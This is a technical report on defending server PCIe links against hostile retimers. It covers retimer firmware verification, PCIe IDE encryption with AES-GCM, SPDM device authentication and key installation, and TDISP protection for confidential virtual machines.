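NVIDIA's procedure for updating retimer firmware requires a BMC login but does not describe a signature check on the package, though the BMC may perform one. NVIDIA's release notes list external roots of trust (ERoTs), which are security chips that protect the firmware of other chips. One serves the BMC and another serves the system BIOS, the firmware that starts the main processors. The GPU tray also has an ERoT, but the notes do not specify which components it covers, and they list no ERoT for the retimers. Protecting the BMC's firmware helps the retimers indirectly, because altered BMC firmware could write to their memory, but it does not help against someone who has stolen an administrator's password.

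*Code Update Design* (Gill, 2023) includes an image verification step in OpenBMC's general update process. If verification fails, the BMC marks the image as invalid and stops the update. However, the design lets vendors choose any image format and does not require verification to include a signature check.

A BMC can match a firmware image to the hardware by a vendor number and a hardware name. OpenBMC's *EEPROM Device Update Daemon* gives both for the retimer on the Harma board. These labels keep an administrator from installing firmware meant for another part, but they do not stop an attacker, who can copy them. The code that writes the EEPROM does not check signatures or compare versions, so any such check has to happen elsewhere in the BMC's software.

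### Secure boot in current retimers

With secure boot, permanent code in the chip verifies the manufacturer's signature on the firmware before running it. This protects the retimer even if an attacker controls the BMC or rewrites the EEPROM directly with the board on a workbench.

Microchip documents secure boot most clearly. Its April 2026 brochure for a PCIe 6.0 retimer lists it by name, along with "Advanced security using Caliptra 2.0". Caliptra is an open-source design for a root of trust that chip makers build into their products. Broadcom's brief lists a "Secured bootloader of firmware from the ROM", which probably means a signature check, although the brief does not mention signatures or keys.

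Astera Labs' 2025 brief and its newer product page, *Aries 7 PCIe Smart Retimer*, do not list secure boot. Marvell's brief does not list it either, although it is detailed enough to include the spacing of the solder balls. Converge Digest's article on the Chinese manufacturer Montage, *Montage Technology Samples PCIe 6.x/CXL 3.x Retimer Chips*, emphasises signal processing, telemetry and link training.

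| Retimer family | Secure boot | Signed attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Microchip XpressConnect, PCIe 6.0 | Documented | Not documented, though Caliptra could support it |
| Broadcom BCM85668, PCIe 6.0 | "Secured bootloader", no details | Not documented |
| Marvell Alaska P, PCIe 6.0 | Not documented | Not documented |
| Astera Labs Aries, PCIe 4.0 to 7.0 | Not documented | Not documented |

A feature listed as "not documented" may still be present. None of these manufacturers states that its retimer lacks secure boot, and short sales documents leave out a great deal. Astera Labs refers readers to its data sheets, but Chou notes in *Kernel driver pt5161l* that the PT5161L's data sheet is not public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the retimer in the DGX H100 verifies its firmware. A large buyer could require the manufacturer to answer that question as a condition of purchase.

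A retimer with secure boot may still accept old firmware, because the manufacturer signed that too. Rollback protection prevents this by making the chip reject any version below a permanently stored minimum. The retimer documents from these four manufacturers do not mention rollback protection. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 Firmware Update Guide* has a chapter called "Forcing a Firmware Downgrade", but the guide's contents page does not show which components the chapter covers.

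Operators have good reason to want downgrades, since a new version can be worse than the old one. But an attacker could also use a downgrade. In the Dell case, someone who restored a genuine older version might bring back the problem of lost GPUs without having to forge a signature.

### Version numbers and attestation

The Linux driver that Chou documents lets operators read a running PT5161L retimer's temperature, firmware version, load status and heartbeat over I2C. The load status shows whether the firmware loaded properly, and the heartbeat shows whether the chip's main microcontroller is still working. In the source code that Google hosts, the driver reads both from registers in the retimer.

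OpenBMC uses the same driver to fill in its firmware inventory. In September 2025 OpenBMC changed the code so that the BMC reads the version only after the load status is normal. During the test on Harma, one retimer's status was "abnormal" at first, and a little later the BMC recorded version 2.8.19 for both retimers on the board.

This information can help find retimers that have stalled or missed an update. But every value comes from the chip being checked, so it does not count as attestation. Malicious firmware could return the expected version, a normal load status and a steady heartbeat. The expected version is therefore only weak evidence that the firmware is genuine, though an unexpected one is a good reason to investigate.

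The BMC could make a stronger check by reading the EEPROM and comparing its contents with the server maker's image. This would catch altered firmware that reports the correct version number. But the check works only if the BMC has not been compromised, and it cannot detect a substituted retimer that does not use the EEPROM. It also does not show what firmware the retimer has been running since it last started.

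For attestation, the retimer would have to keep its signing key and the code that measures its firmware where that firmware cannot access them. Data centre devices commonly use the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) to deliver the signed evidence. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists SPDM support in an NVLink switch chip, three generations of ConnectX network adapter and the BlueField-3 data processor. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* adds the external root of trust to the list. Neither document lists a retimer, but both cover NVIDIA's own networking products, so they do not show whether chips from Astera Labs support SPDM.

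The Open Compute Project (2020), an industry group that shares data centre hardware designs, published common requirements for attesting server components, and in 2023 it added a profile for SPDM. Retimer makers could follow that profile, but its existence does not show that any of them do. Going by published descriptions, Microchip comes closest, because Caliptra can measure firmware and sign the result. Microchip does not explain in its brochure whether a server operator can request that signed measurement from the retimer.

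### A precedent from PCIe switches

The nearest public precedent for an attack through retimer memory involves PCIe switches. *PCIe Device Attacks*, presented at the Black Hat security conference in 2021 by Intel researchers Khattri, Kodalapura and Nguyen, showed the effects of changing the contents of a switch's EEPROM. This memory can hold port settings, electrical parameters and, if the switch has a microcontroller, its firmware.

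The team first changed the switch's revision number, which software can normally read but not change. They then gave the switch an identity that the PCIe standard treats as invalid. The computer no longer detected the switch or any of the devices behind it, and software could not repair the damage.

Khattri and colleagues also found a debugging feature in a switch that let host software send custom PCIe packets. The hardware had no way to turn this feature off. Retimers also have debugging circuits. Broadcom and Marvell both list an embedded logic analyser, which records signals inside the chip, but their briefs do not show whether it can record packet contents.

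The comparison with retimers has limits. A retimer has no PCIe identity to falsify, so bad settings would more likely produce a slow, unstable or dead link. Host software can reach a switch's controls over PCIe, whereas server makers instruct users to update retimers through the BMC. That separation may not hold for every product, because Microchip offers a diagnostic and configuration tool that can also connect over PCIe. The EEPROM experiment also changed only settings and caused an outage, so it is not evidence that new firmware could make a retimer read or rewrite traffic.

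The switches were also older designs. Khattri and colleagues note that newer ones support secure boot, and Microchip (2025) advertises secure boot and a hardware root of trust for its PCIe 6.0 switches. For the EEPROM, the Intel team recommends a recovery mode in the chip's ROM and write protection once the board leaves production. A recovery mode would suit retimers well. Permanent write protection would also block repairs such as Dell's, so an operator who wants those updates needs a retimer that verifies signatures.

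## How IDE encrypts and authenticates packets

With IDE, the port at one end encrypts the packet data and adds a MAC, which the port at the other end checks. This protection does not depend on the retimer's firmware or on whether the retimer checks a signature.

### The attacks IDE was designed against

IDE responds to a change in who has physical access to servers. *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL* (Solomon, 2023) describes how companies used to run their own data centres with trusted staff, so an intruder probing the connections inside a running machine seemed very unlikely. Cloud customers now rent servers that may be on another continent. According to *Protecting Data over PCIe & CXL in Cloud Computing* (Neustadter, 2022), PCI-SIG added IDE to PCIe 5.0 in late 2020 and to PCIe 6.0 in early 2022. Neustadter lists observation, tampering, deletion, insertion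 and replay as the attacks IDE guards against.

*Compute Express Link (CXL) Link-level Integrity and Data Encryption (CXL IDE)*, by Intel engineers Makaram and Harriman (2021), sets out the threat model in more detail. CXL is a related standard that runs over PCIe wiring, and its ordinary device traffic follows the PCIe rules for IDE. The assumed attacker has hardware skills and can insert an interposer to read, change, inject or replay packets, or swap a trusted device for another. The trusted components are the IDE circuits in the root port and the endpoint, the agent that sets up the keys and, in CXL, the switch. Denial of service is out of scope, so IDE does not guarantee that packets will arrive.

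This threat model includes retimers. *Overcoming Verification Hurdles in IDE and TDISP Systems* (Manocha, 2025) lists purpose-built interposers and "malicious Extension Devices like switch or Retimer" among the physical threats. IDE works the same way whether an attacker altered the retimer's firmware, replaced the chip or added an interposer, because in each case the attacker controls the bits on the link but lacks the keys.

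### Why a retimer can carry packets it cannot read

*Introducing PCIe's Integrity and Data Encryption Feature (IDE)* (Goncalves, 2023) describes IDE as a separate layer between the transaction layer and the data link layer. The sending port encrypts the data and attaches the MAC before the data link layer adds the sequence number and LCRC. The receiving port checks the LCRC first and forwards only packets that pass this check to the IDE layer.

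A stock retimer works at the physical layer, where encrypted bits look like any others. IDE also leaves link training unprotected and unchanged, so the retimer needs no key, extra circuits or firmware update. A server maker could therefore run IDE over retimers already on the board, provided the processor and the device both support it.

When an LCRC check fails, the sender's data link layer resends its stored encrypted copy of the packet without involving the IDE layer. A hostile retimer can force such a retry at any time, but the retry exposes only the same ciphertext.

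Intel's patent *Securing platform link with encryption* (Harriman, Makaram and colleagues, 2021) also covers placing the encryption engine lower, between the data link and physical layers. An engine there could protect only one link at a time, because a switch has to read and renumber each packet. Packets encrypted above the data link layer can pass through a switch with their encryption intact.

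### One write through AES-GCM

IDE uses AES-GCM, a common method of authenticated encryption that combines the AES cipher with a keyed checksum (MAC). Williams's *PCI/IDE* added register definitions from the PCIe 6.2 specification to Linux, and these list one algorithm, AES-GCM with a 256-bit key and a 96-bit MAC. Both ports receive the key beforehand through an authenticated session with the device.

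Each encryption also needs a nonce, a number that a port must never use twice with the same key. IDE ports generate nonces by counting. CHIPS Alliance's *IDE_KM*, the documentation of an open-source implementation, shows that a port receives a 64-bit starting value with each key. For CXL memory traffic, Makaram and Harriman give the layout of the full 96-bit nonce: a 4-bit number for the type of traffic, 28 zero bits and a 64-bit counter. The 64-bit value in PCIe would fit the same layout. Both ports keep the same count, so the nonce does not need to travel with the packet.

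To encrypt the write, the processor's port feeds the key, the nonce and a block number into AES, which returns 128 bits that look random to anyone without the key. The port XORs the first 32 of these bits with the four bytes of data. The GPU's port produces the same bits and XORs them with the encrypted bytes to recover 4,096.

The port then computes the MAC. It divides the readable fields and the ciphertext into 128-bit blocks, fills up incomplete blocks with zeros and adds a final block that states the lengths. Starting from X₀ = 0, it processes each block B in turn:

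Xᵢ = (Xᵢ₋₁ XOR Bᵢ) · H

H is a secret value derived from the key, and the dot is a form of multiplication whose result always fits in 128 bits. The small write takes four blocks: two for the prefix and header, one for the data and one for the lengths. The port XORs the final X with another AES output that depends on the nonce, and sends the first 96 bits of the result as the MAC.

A nonce must never repeat. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that even one repetition could let an attacker infer secret key material. Two packets with the same nonce would have the same AES output, so XORing their ciphertexts would cancel that output and reveal how the plaintexts differ. An attacker could also use the packets' MACs to work out H and then forge other MACs.

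The protected write has these parts when the link uses ordinary packets instead of PCIe 6.0 flits:

| Part | Size | Can a retimer read it? | Does the MAC cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence number | 12 bits | Yes | No |
| IDE prefix | 4 bytes | Yes | Yes |
| Header with a 64-bit address | 16 bytes | Yes | Yes |
| Data | 4 bytes here | No | Yes |
| Plaintext checksum (PCRC), optional | 4 bytes | No | Yes |
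| MAC | 12 bytes | Yes | – |
| LCRC | 4 bytes | Yes | No |

The PCRC catches faults inside the encryption circuits, such as a bit that flips between the port reading the data and encrypting it.

The IDE prefix identifies the packet's protected connection and key. *Stream routing and ide enhancements for PCIe* (2025), an Intel patent, describes the prefix's fields. An 8-bit stream number identifies the connection. Single bits indicate which of two key sets applies (K), whether a MAC follows (M), whether there is a PCRC (P) and whether the packet came from a trusted execution environment (T). The prefix also contains a count of posted requests, which helps the receiver detect reordering. In flit mode, an extension of the header holds the same fields.

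The header stays readable because switches need the address in it. A retimer can read it too, and IDE only partly limits what an observer can learn from it.

### Separate counters for three kinds of packet

PCIe divides packets into three types. A posted request, such as a memory write, gets no reply. A non-posted request, such as a memory read, gets a reply called a completion, which is the third type. PCIe allows some packets to overtake others so that, for example, a blocked read does not hold up the writes behind it.

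PCIe allows a write to overtake a read. If both used the same counter, the receiver would decrypt each with the other's nonce and reject both. Harriman and colleagues solve this by giving each packet type its own sub-stream, with a separate key and counter. With three sub-streams in each direction, a connection uses six keys at a time and holds twelve when both key sets are loaded. Packets within one sub-stream must arrive in order, or their nonces will not match.

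Separate counters alone would let an attacker move a read ahead of an earlier write, since each packet would still match its own counter. The prefix's count of posted requests prevents this. *Secure Stream Protocol For Serial Interconnect* (Shanbhogue, Chhabra and colleagues, 2019) describes such a count in an Intel design that preceded IDE. The sender counts the posted requests it has sent since its last read or completion and puts that number in the next read or completion. The receiver counts the posted requests that arrive and subtracts the sender's number from its own count. If the result is below zero, the receiver ends the session.

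For example, a processor may send two writes and then a read carrying the count 2. If they arrive in order, the receiver counts 2 writes, then subtracts the read's count to get 0. If a hostile retimer holds back the second write until after the read, the receiver computes 1 − 2 = −1 and detects the reordering. If a third write, sent after the read, legitimately overtakes the read, the receiver computes 3 − 2 = 1 and carries on.

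*Verification of Integrity and Data Encryption(IDE) for PCIe Devices* (Soni, 2021) describes counters of this kind in the finished standard. These counters can fail by underflow or overflow, and the ports also exchange synchronisation messages.

### Changing keys and stopping after an error

Two key sets let the ports change keys without pausing traffic. While set 0 is in use, the host's key manager loads set 1 into both ports. The sender then flips the K bit in the prefix, and the receiver decrypts that packet and later ones with the new key. Manocha notes that each sub-stream switches separately. After a sub-stream switches, its old key set is invalid, and the key manager must reload that set before the next change.

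At 32 bytes per packet, a PCIe 5.0 x16 link carries about two billion packets per second in each direction, so the 64-bit counter would last about 300 years and would not force a key change in practice. Regular key changes still limit how much recorded traffic an attacker could decrypt with a single stolen key.

A stream, IDE's term for a protected connection, is either secure or insecure. Intel's guide for device makers (2023) requires a device to move a stream to the insecure state after a failed MAC check or a counter underflow or overflow. According to Soni, the error also makes the key and nonce invalid. The ports can use the stream again only after they receive new keys and software re-enables it.

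Because of this strictness, a hostile retimer can easily disrupt service by flipping one bit in a protected packet and recalculating the LCRC, which brings down the stream. The resulting IDE error is a useful warning to the operator, because ordinary noise would almost always fail the LCRC check and lead to a retry before the packet reached the IDE layer. But an IDE error does not prove an attack. According to the 2025 Intel patent, misconfigured packet routes produce an error that looks the same and typically causes a hard failure of the protected workload.

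### Link streams and Selective streams

A Link stream protects all packets between two directly connected ports. If a path contains a switch, each Link stream on the path ends at the switch, which holds the keys. The switch decrypts each packet, chooses an output port and encrypts the packet again if the next link also has a Link stream. A compromised switch could therefore read and change these packets.

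A Selective stream runs from the root port to the endpoint through any switches between them, and only the two ends hold the keys. A switch can read the header and copy the ciphertext, but it cannot decrypt the data or alter a packet undetected. Selective streams can also connect two devices to each other, such as two GPUs behind the same switch.

The table below covers a path from the processor through retimer A, a switch, and retimer B to the GPU. "Headers only" means that the observer can read only the headers but can also copy the ciphertext.

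| Protection | Who holds keys | Retimer A can read | Switch can read | Retimer B can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | Everything | Everything | Everything |
| Link stream on the processor's link only | Processor and switch | Headers only | Everything | Everything |
| Link streams on both links | Processor, switch and GPU | Headers only | Everything | Headers only |
| Selective stream | Processor and GPU | Headers only, for selected packets | Headers only, for selected packets | Headers only, for selected packets |

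The sender assigns a memory request to a Selective stream if the destination address lies within a configured range and the packet has the right traffic class (a priority label). A completion uses the same stream as the request it answers. Some packet types, including the old I/O reads and writes, cannot use a Selective stream. According to Intel, packets that match no Selective stream go to the default Selective stream if there is one, then to a Link stream, and otherwise travel unprotected. If someone sets the address range too small, all three chips can read and change whatever falls outside it.

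According to Goncalves, a port can have at most 8 Link streams and 256 Selective streams. Williams expects hardware to support only 4 to 8 streams for the foreseeable future. His Linux patch covers only Selective streams because the security managers for protected virtual machines mostly expect them and because they require trust in fewer components.

According to Solomon, one advantage of Link streams is that the secure connection fails to start if someone adds a malicious switch between two ports that expect a direct connection. An added retimer does not cause this failure, because it is not a PCIe port and forwards the set-up messages like any other traffic. An operator therefore cannot use a working Link stream as evidence that nobody has inserted a retimer.

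### Hiding part of the header

PCIe 6.0 added an option to encrypt some of the header of memory requests. It hides the lower part of the address and the byte enables, which mark the bytes that a request uses within a four-byte word. Chhabriya (2024), in *Partial Header Encryption in Integrity and Data Encryption for PCIe*, lists four modes besides "off". The number of address bits hidden determines how precisely an observer can locate each access:

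| Address bits hidden | Smallest area an observer can identify |
|---|---|
| 2 to 17 | 256 KiB |
| 2 to 25 | 64 MiB |
| 2 to 33 | 16 GiB |
| 2 to 41 | 4 TiB |

If a GPU's memory occupies a 128 GiB range of addresses, the third mode reveals which eighth of that range a request concerns, and the fourth reveals nothing about the location within the GPU's memory. But a switch must route the packet by the visible bits. If two GPUs behind one switch have addresses within the same 4 TiB area, the fourth mode would hide the bits that distinguish them. The best mode depends on how the server assigns addresses.

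The sender places the byte enables and the address bits to be hidden ahead of the data and encrypts them all together. Even a read request, which carries no data, therefore has an encrypted part. The packet's type and length remain visible in every mode. Both ports must support this header encryption, which Intel's guide treats as optional.

The 2025 Intel patent also describes switches that route packets by stream number instead of address, which would let the sender encrypt the whole header and leave only the prefix readable. The patent describes this as a possible addition to the specification.

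### The altered write with IDE on

A hostile retimer again tries to change 4,096 to 8,192. It removes the scrambling and, if partial header encryption is off, reads the header. The data is now ciphertext, but the attacker may be able to guess from the address and an earlier study of the driver that the value is 4,096.

Encryption alone would not stop the change. Because AES-GCM encrypts by XOR, flipping a bit in the ciphertext flips the same bit in the decrypted data. The two values differ in two bits, so the attacker can turn one into the other without the key:

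0001000000000000 XOR 0011000000000000 = 0010000000000000

The retimer flips the two bits and corrects the LCRC. The packet passes the checks in the GPU's data link layer, which acknowledges it. The IDE layer then computes the MAC and rejects the packet because the MAC does not match.

An attacker who alters a packet can correct its LCRC but cannot correct the MAC in the same way, because a change D in the data block changes the final X by D · H · H, and the attacker does not know H. A random guess at the 96-bit MAC has about a 1 in 8 × 10²⁸ chance of being right, and one wrong guess ends the stream.

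Makaram and Harriman describe two modes for CXL memory traffic, which differ in when the receiver checks the MAC. In containment mode, the receiver holds data back until the check passes. In skid mode, it may release data before the check, which saves time. Rambus' *PCI Express 5.0 Controller* (2023) lists both modes for its PCIe IDE engine. If a GPU used skid mode, it could briefly act on 8,192 before the check failed, so its designers would have to keep any results from leaving the chip during that time.

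The processor may not learn of the failure at once, because the GPU has already acknowledged the write at the data link layer and no other reply is due. The GPU's port can send an error message, but Intel warns that an attacker in the middle can block or delay error reports. The driver may then notice the failure only when a later read goes unanswered.

### Deletion, replay, injection and reordering

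If a purpose-built retimer deletes a packet and hides the gap from the data link layer, IDE still detects the deletion when another protected packet arrives. For example, if write 7 is deleted and write 8 follows, the receiver still expects nonce 7, so the MAC check on write 8 fails. If a read follows instead, its count of posted requests is higher than the number the receiver has received. Until another protected packet arrives, the receiver cannot distinguish a deleted write from one that was never sent, so an attacker can suppress the last write before a long pause without immediate detection.

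Replay fails for a similar reason. The retimer could record a valid write, give it a new sequence number and LCRC, and send it again later. By then the receiver's counter has advanced, so the old MAC does not match. A recording from before a key change also fails, because the key is different.

An attacker who injects a packet with an IDE prefix has to guess a valid MAC. The attacker could instead inject an ordinary packet with no prefix, which a port with only Selective streams may accept because IDE secures only the packets assigned to a stream. To block such packets, the device has to know which of its memory to protect. According to Intel, TDISP requires an interface in protected operation to reject unencrypted requests to its protected memory.

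IDE detects any reordering within a sub-stream. In Ying's example, a flag arrives before its data, and IDE detects this because both are memory writes and share one counter. The receiver also uses a count of posted requests to detect a read or completion that overtakes an earlier write. PCIe permits writes to overtake reads, so a retimer can still cause that reordering. The published rules also left gaps in this area. The problems covered in Vulners' *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* include a reordering flaw that came to light in 2025.

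A retimer can also delay every packet by the same amount. The counters record order but not time, so IDE does not detect the delay.

### The cost in bandwidth and delay

According to Intel, a 256-byte write with a 64-bit address has a 16-byte header, so it occupies 272 bytes before the data link layer adds anything. IDE adds a 4-byte prefix and a 12-byte MAC, which brings the total to 288 bytes.

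To reduce this overhead, several packets can share one MAC, which IDE calls aggregation. Each packet keeps its own prefix, and the MAC travels with the last packet of the group. They must all belong to the same stream and sub-stream. Rambus supports groups of up to eight packets.

| Packets per MAC | Extra bytes per packet | Average packet size | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 288 bytes | 5.9% |
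| 2 | 10 | 282 bytes | 3.7% |
| 4 | 7 | 279 bytes | 2.6% |
| 8 | 5.5 | 277.5 bytes | 2.0% |

A PCIe 5.0 x16 link with 63 gigabytes per second could carry at most 59.3 gigabytes of data per second in these writes without IDE, 56.0 with a MAC on each packet, and 58.1 with one MAC per group of eight. These figures leave out the optional PCRC and the bytes that the lower layers add to every packet. The relative overhead is much larger for small packets. A four-byte write grows by 80 percent, from 20 to 36 bytes, but such writes make up little of the traffic when a server loads a model.

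Sharing a MAC saves bandwidth but can also add delay. If the receiver holds data until the check passes, the first packet in a group of eight must wait about 31 nanoseconds on the same link for 1,944 more bytes to arrive.

Encryption can be very fast in hardware because the next nonce is known in advance. A port can run AES before the data arrives and then needs only an XOR. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* puts the added delay of this step at close to zero, with the MAC calculation following separately. At 63 gigabytes per second, the engine has to process almost four billion 16-byte blocks per second in each direction, or four per cycle at 1 GHz. Four blocks are 512 bits, which is the width of the data path Rambus offers. Synopsys offers up to 1,024 bits in its engine for PCIe 7.0.

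Manufacturers publish little about how much overhead IDE adds. Rambus and Synopsys advertise low latency, and Synopsys also advertises a small chip area, but their product descriptions give no figures for an IDE engine. Ying acknowledges that IDE adds latency and complexity. To find the exact effect on a server, a buyer would have to measure it with IDE on and off.

Measurements of software encryption show why designers put IDE in hardware. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) tested a system in which the main processor encrypts data before sending it to the GPU. One core encrypted at most 13.9 gigabytes per second with AES-GCM, and the protected PCIe path carried about 10. At the single-core rate, filling a PCIe 5.0 x16 link in one direction would take between four and five cores.

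## How devices are authenticated, keys installed and TDISP applied

IDE protects against a hostile retimer only if the processor shares its keys with the right GPU and not with an attacker's chip. When a server starts, neither port has a key, and the processor must install one over the same link that the retimer may control. The processor must also verify which device is at the other end.

### Discovery over an unprotected link

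Setup starts with ordinary, unencrypted reads of each PCIe device's configuration registers, which list the device's features. Host software checks them for IDE and for Data Object Exchange (DOE), a mailbox for exchanging messages with a device before its driver is running. Software writes a message to one mailbox register 32 bits at a time, sets a bit to submit it, and reads the reply from another register. According to Intel, the device must answer within one second.

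The mailbox carries SPDM, the protocol by which a device proves its identity and opens an encrypted session. The host and device first agree on a protocol version and algorithms, and the device then sends a chain of certificates. Each certificate is used to verify the next, starting from a root certificate that the verifier already trusts. The last one contains the device's public key, and the matching private key stays inside the chip. Intel's architecture specification for TDX Connect, its implementation of TDISP, describes a separate key pair for each individual device (Intel, 2023), so the certificate identifies one particular GPU as well as its maker.

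On the host, a trusted component called the TEE security manager (TSM) conducts the exchange. The hypervisor operates the mailbox but only passes on messages that the TSM has prepared. Intel (2022) explains in a white paper on software support for TDISP that this holds for every message, whether the hypervisor or a confidential VM made the request. An untrusted hypervisor can therefore delay, drop or alter the messages, as a hostile retimer can, so the protocols have to withstand both.

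### Why a retimer that relays every message learns no key

A certificate is public, so a retimer could copy one and present it as its own. SPDM prevents this by combining a signature with a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which two parties derive a shared secret by exchanging values that anyone may see.

The principle works with small numbers. Suppose both sides use the base 5 and keep only the remainder after division by 23 (written "mod 23"). The processor picks the secret exponent 6 and sends 8. The GPU picks 15 and sends 19:

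5⁶ mod 23 = 8 and 5¹⁵ mod 23 = 19

Each side then raises the value it received to its own secret exponent, and both get the same result:

19⁶ mod 23 = 8¹⁵ mod 23 = 2

The retimer has relayed 8 and 19, but it needs one of the secret exponents to calculate 2. With numbers this small, it could try every exponent. The devices that Intel describes use elliptic curves of 256 or 384 bits, which leave too many possibilities to search.

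The retimer could replace the processor's 8 with 10, which is 5³ mod 23, so that the GPU shares a secret with the retimer. The GPU's signature reveals the change because it covers a digest of the conversation so far, including both public values. The GPU's copy of the conversation contains 10 and the processor's copy contains 8, so the processor's check of the signature fails. The retimer cannot make a new signature without the GPU's private key. The signed conversation also includes the choice of algorithms, so the check also fails if the retimer removed the stronger ones from the list.

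The processor replies with a MAC based on the new secret, which confirms that both ends derived the same keys. The two ends then encrypt and authenticate their SPDM messages. The GPU uses this session to report its measurements, which are digests of its firmware and configuration. A recording of an earlier session is useless to an attacker because both sides choose new secret exponents for each session.

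This procedure adds little to the time a server takes to start. In *Benchmarking the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) for component authentication*, Alves, Albertini and Simplicio (2023) implemented SPDM on a simple virtual device and found that the start-up phase took tens of milliseconds. A real GPU may be faster or slower.

Intel's host does not prove its identity to the device, so a purpose-built retimer could pose as a host and open its own session with the GPU. This would not expose the VM's data, because the retimer still could not impersonate the GPU to the processor. It also could not add its own keys to the processor's stream, because the GPU must refuse keys for the same sub-stream if they come from different sessions. The GPU must also receive its TDISP messages in the same session as its IDE keys. If the GPU holds secrets that only certain hosts may use, it has to authenticate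 the host by some additional method.

### Installing the keys in both ports

The TSM then installs the IDE keys over the encrypted session, using a set of messages called IDE key management (IDE_KM). In TDX Connect, the TSM is mainly the TDX module, the software that isolates confidential VMs on Intel processors. The module generates a key, writes it to the root port through registers that no other software can write, and sends the same key to the GPU in an encrypted KEY_PROG message. Each of the stream's six keys needs its own message.

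Another series of messages, K_SET_GO, activates the keys. The hypervisor then sets an enable bit in the GPU, and the TDX module sets one at the root port. Software must prevent either port from sending encrypted packets before the other is ready, because the receiver would reject them. An interrupt from the GPU could be lost this way, so Intel suggests that software temporarily stop the GPU from starting transfers.

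By this point, a retimer on the link may have copied the certificates, both public values, the signature and every encrypted message, but none of these gives it a key. The hypervisor carried the same messages and cannot get a key from them either. *TDISP enablement*, a message from an AMD engineer to Linux developers, describes a similar arrangement in which AMD's secure processor programs the keys without revealing them to the host operating system.

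### A retimer that hides encryption support

The initial reads of the configuration registers are unencrypted, so a retimer with packet-editing circuits can change the replies. It could remove IDE from the GPU's list of features, making it look like an older device to the processor. If the host then continued without encryption, the attacker would have bypassed IDE without breaking any cryptography.

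The defence against a retimer that hides IDE is to stop setup when the capability appears to be missing. The first step of Intel's example procedure includes the instruction "Stop if no capability". TDX Connect also enforces this rule in hardware and in the TDX module. Trusted traffic between a confidential VM and a device may use only Selective streams whose keys the TSM installed over SPDM, so hiding IDE prevents trusted traffic.

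Operators still have two gaps to close. An ordinary server without confidential VMs has no such enforcement, and software that turns on IDE "where available" would accept the false reply. A confidential VM may also still use the GPU as an untrusted device, through memory shared with the hypervisor. In *TDISP enablement*, the GPU's driver inside the VM decides whether to use trusted access, use shared memory or halt. If it uses shared memory, it has to encrypt the data in software, or the attack will still succeed.

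A retimer could also hide a single IDE option, such as partial header encryption. Without that option, the link would still protect the data but reveal more of the addresses. An operator who depends on hidden addresses therefore needs a policy that explicitly requires it.

### A retimer that blocks setup

A retimer can drop any message and so prevent a session from opening. Neither IDE nor TDISP guarantees availability, so the VM's only protection is to withhold secret data until the whole procedure has succeeded. If the procedure is not completed, the VM cannot use the GPU.

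Blocking messages later has the same outcome. The host and the device may agree on a regular heartbeat for the SPDM session, and the device then ends the session if it receives nothing for twice the agreed period. When the session ends, the device also shuts down the IDE stream whose keys were sent through that session.

### Redirection to a different genuine GPU

A subtler attack is to connect the processor to the wrong device. A purpose-built retimer with a second connection could forward the messages to another GPU of the same model, which would present a valid certificate from the same manufacturer. A policy that accepts any GPU from that manufacturer would accept this one. The one-second limit on mailbox replies would not reveal the detour, because a signal could cross a continent many times in one second.

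How much the attacker gains depends on the other GPU. If it is sound and runs current firmware, it protects the VM's data as well as the intended GPU would, and the retimer still has no key. If it runs old firmware with a known flaw, the VM can detect this by comparing the GPU's measurements with the manufacturer's latest reference values.

The attack is most serious if someone has extracted the private key from any one GPU of that model. The attacker could put that key into a substituted retimer, which would complete the exchange with the processor as though it were that GPU and report whatever measurements the VM expects. The retimer could also open its own session with the real GPU, because the GPU does not authenticate its host. It would decrypt each packet from one side and re-encrypt it for the other, with full access to the data.

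To check the individual device, an operator can record each GPU's certificate at installation and reject any other, even a genuine one. The manufacturer can also revoke a GPU's certificate once it knows that the GPU's key has leaked. A cloud customer who wants the stricter check needs to get the list of expected certificates from someone other than the adversary.

### Why a confidential VM needs more than an encrypted link

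When the correct two ports hold the keys, a retimer cannot read the protected data or change it undetected. However, the hypervisor runs on the processor, at one end of the encrypted connection. Once a stream covers the GPU's address range, the root port encrypts every write to that range, whichever software made it. If the hypervisor overwrites the VM's value of 4,096 with 8,192, the packet reaches the GPU with a valid MAC.

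TDISP, which PCI-SIG published in 2022, deals with this problem. *PCI/TSM* (Williams, 2025) describes it as a protocol for extending a confidential VM's trust boundary to a device that can access the VM's private memory. AMD, which helped develop TDISP, says the protocol also requires devices to isolate the VM's data from host software.

Under TDISP, the hypervisor still decides which VM gets which device, but it does not decide whether the VM trusts the device. The TSM enforces the rules on the host. Its counterpart in the GPU is the device security manager (DSM), which is usually firmware with some supporting hardware. The DSM proves the GPU's identity, receives the IDE keys and protects the GPU's configuration.

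The unit assigned to a VM is a TEE device interface (TDI), which can be a whole GPU or one of several functions that the GPU presents to software. Many devices have a physical function for management and several virtual functions that different VMs can use. Solomon explains that TDISP forbids the physical function from weakening the protection of the virtual ones, so whoever manages the GPU does not gain access to each VM's data through the physical function.

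Every TDI is in one of four states:

| State | What happens | Protected GPU memory | GPU access to the VM's private memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONFIG_UNLOCKED | The hypervisor configures the interface | Does not exist yet | None |
| CONFIG_LOCKED | The VM inspects the frozen configuration | Closed to everyone | None |
| RUN | The VM uses the interface | Open to the VM only | Allowed where the VM has agreed |
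| ERROR | The GPU stops protected work after a violation | Closed to everyone | None |

### One GPU function passes to a confidential VM

Suppose the hypervisor is giving one virtual function of a GPU to a confidential VM. The function starts in CONFIG_UNLOCKED, and the hypervisor sets its registers and chooses its addresses. The hypervisor then requests the assignment from the TSM, which checks that no other VM has the function. Next, the hypervisor proposes two sets of address mappings, one for the VM to reach the GPU's memory and registers and one for the GPU to reach the VM's memory. The TSM marks both as pending, so neither works yet.

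Next, the hypervisor gets a lock request from the TSM and delivers it to the GPU. The GPU freezes the function's configuration, finishes or discards earlier transfers, and records which IDE stream the function must use. The function is now in the CONFIG_LOCKED state.

The VM now has to decide whether to accept the GPU. Intel's white paper lists four questions for the VM to settle first:

1. Are the GPU's identity and measurements acceptable?
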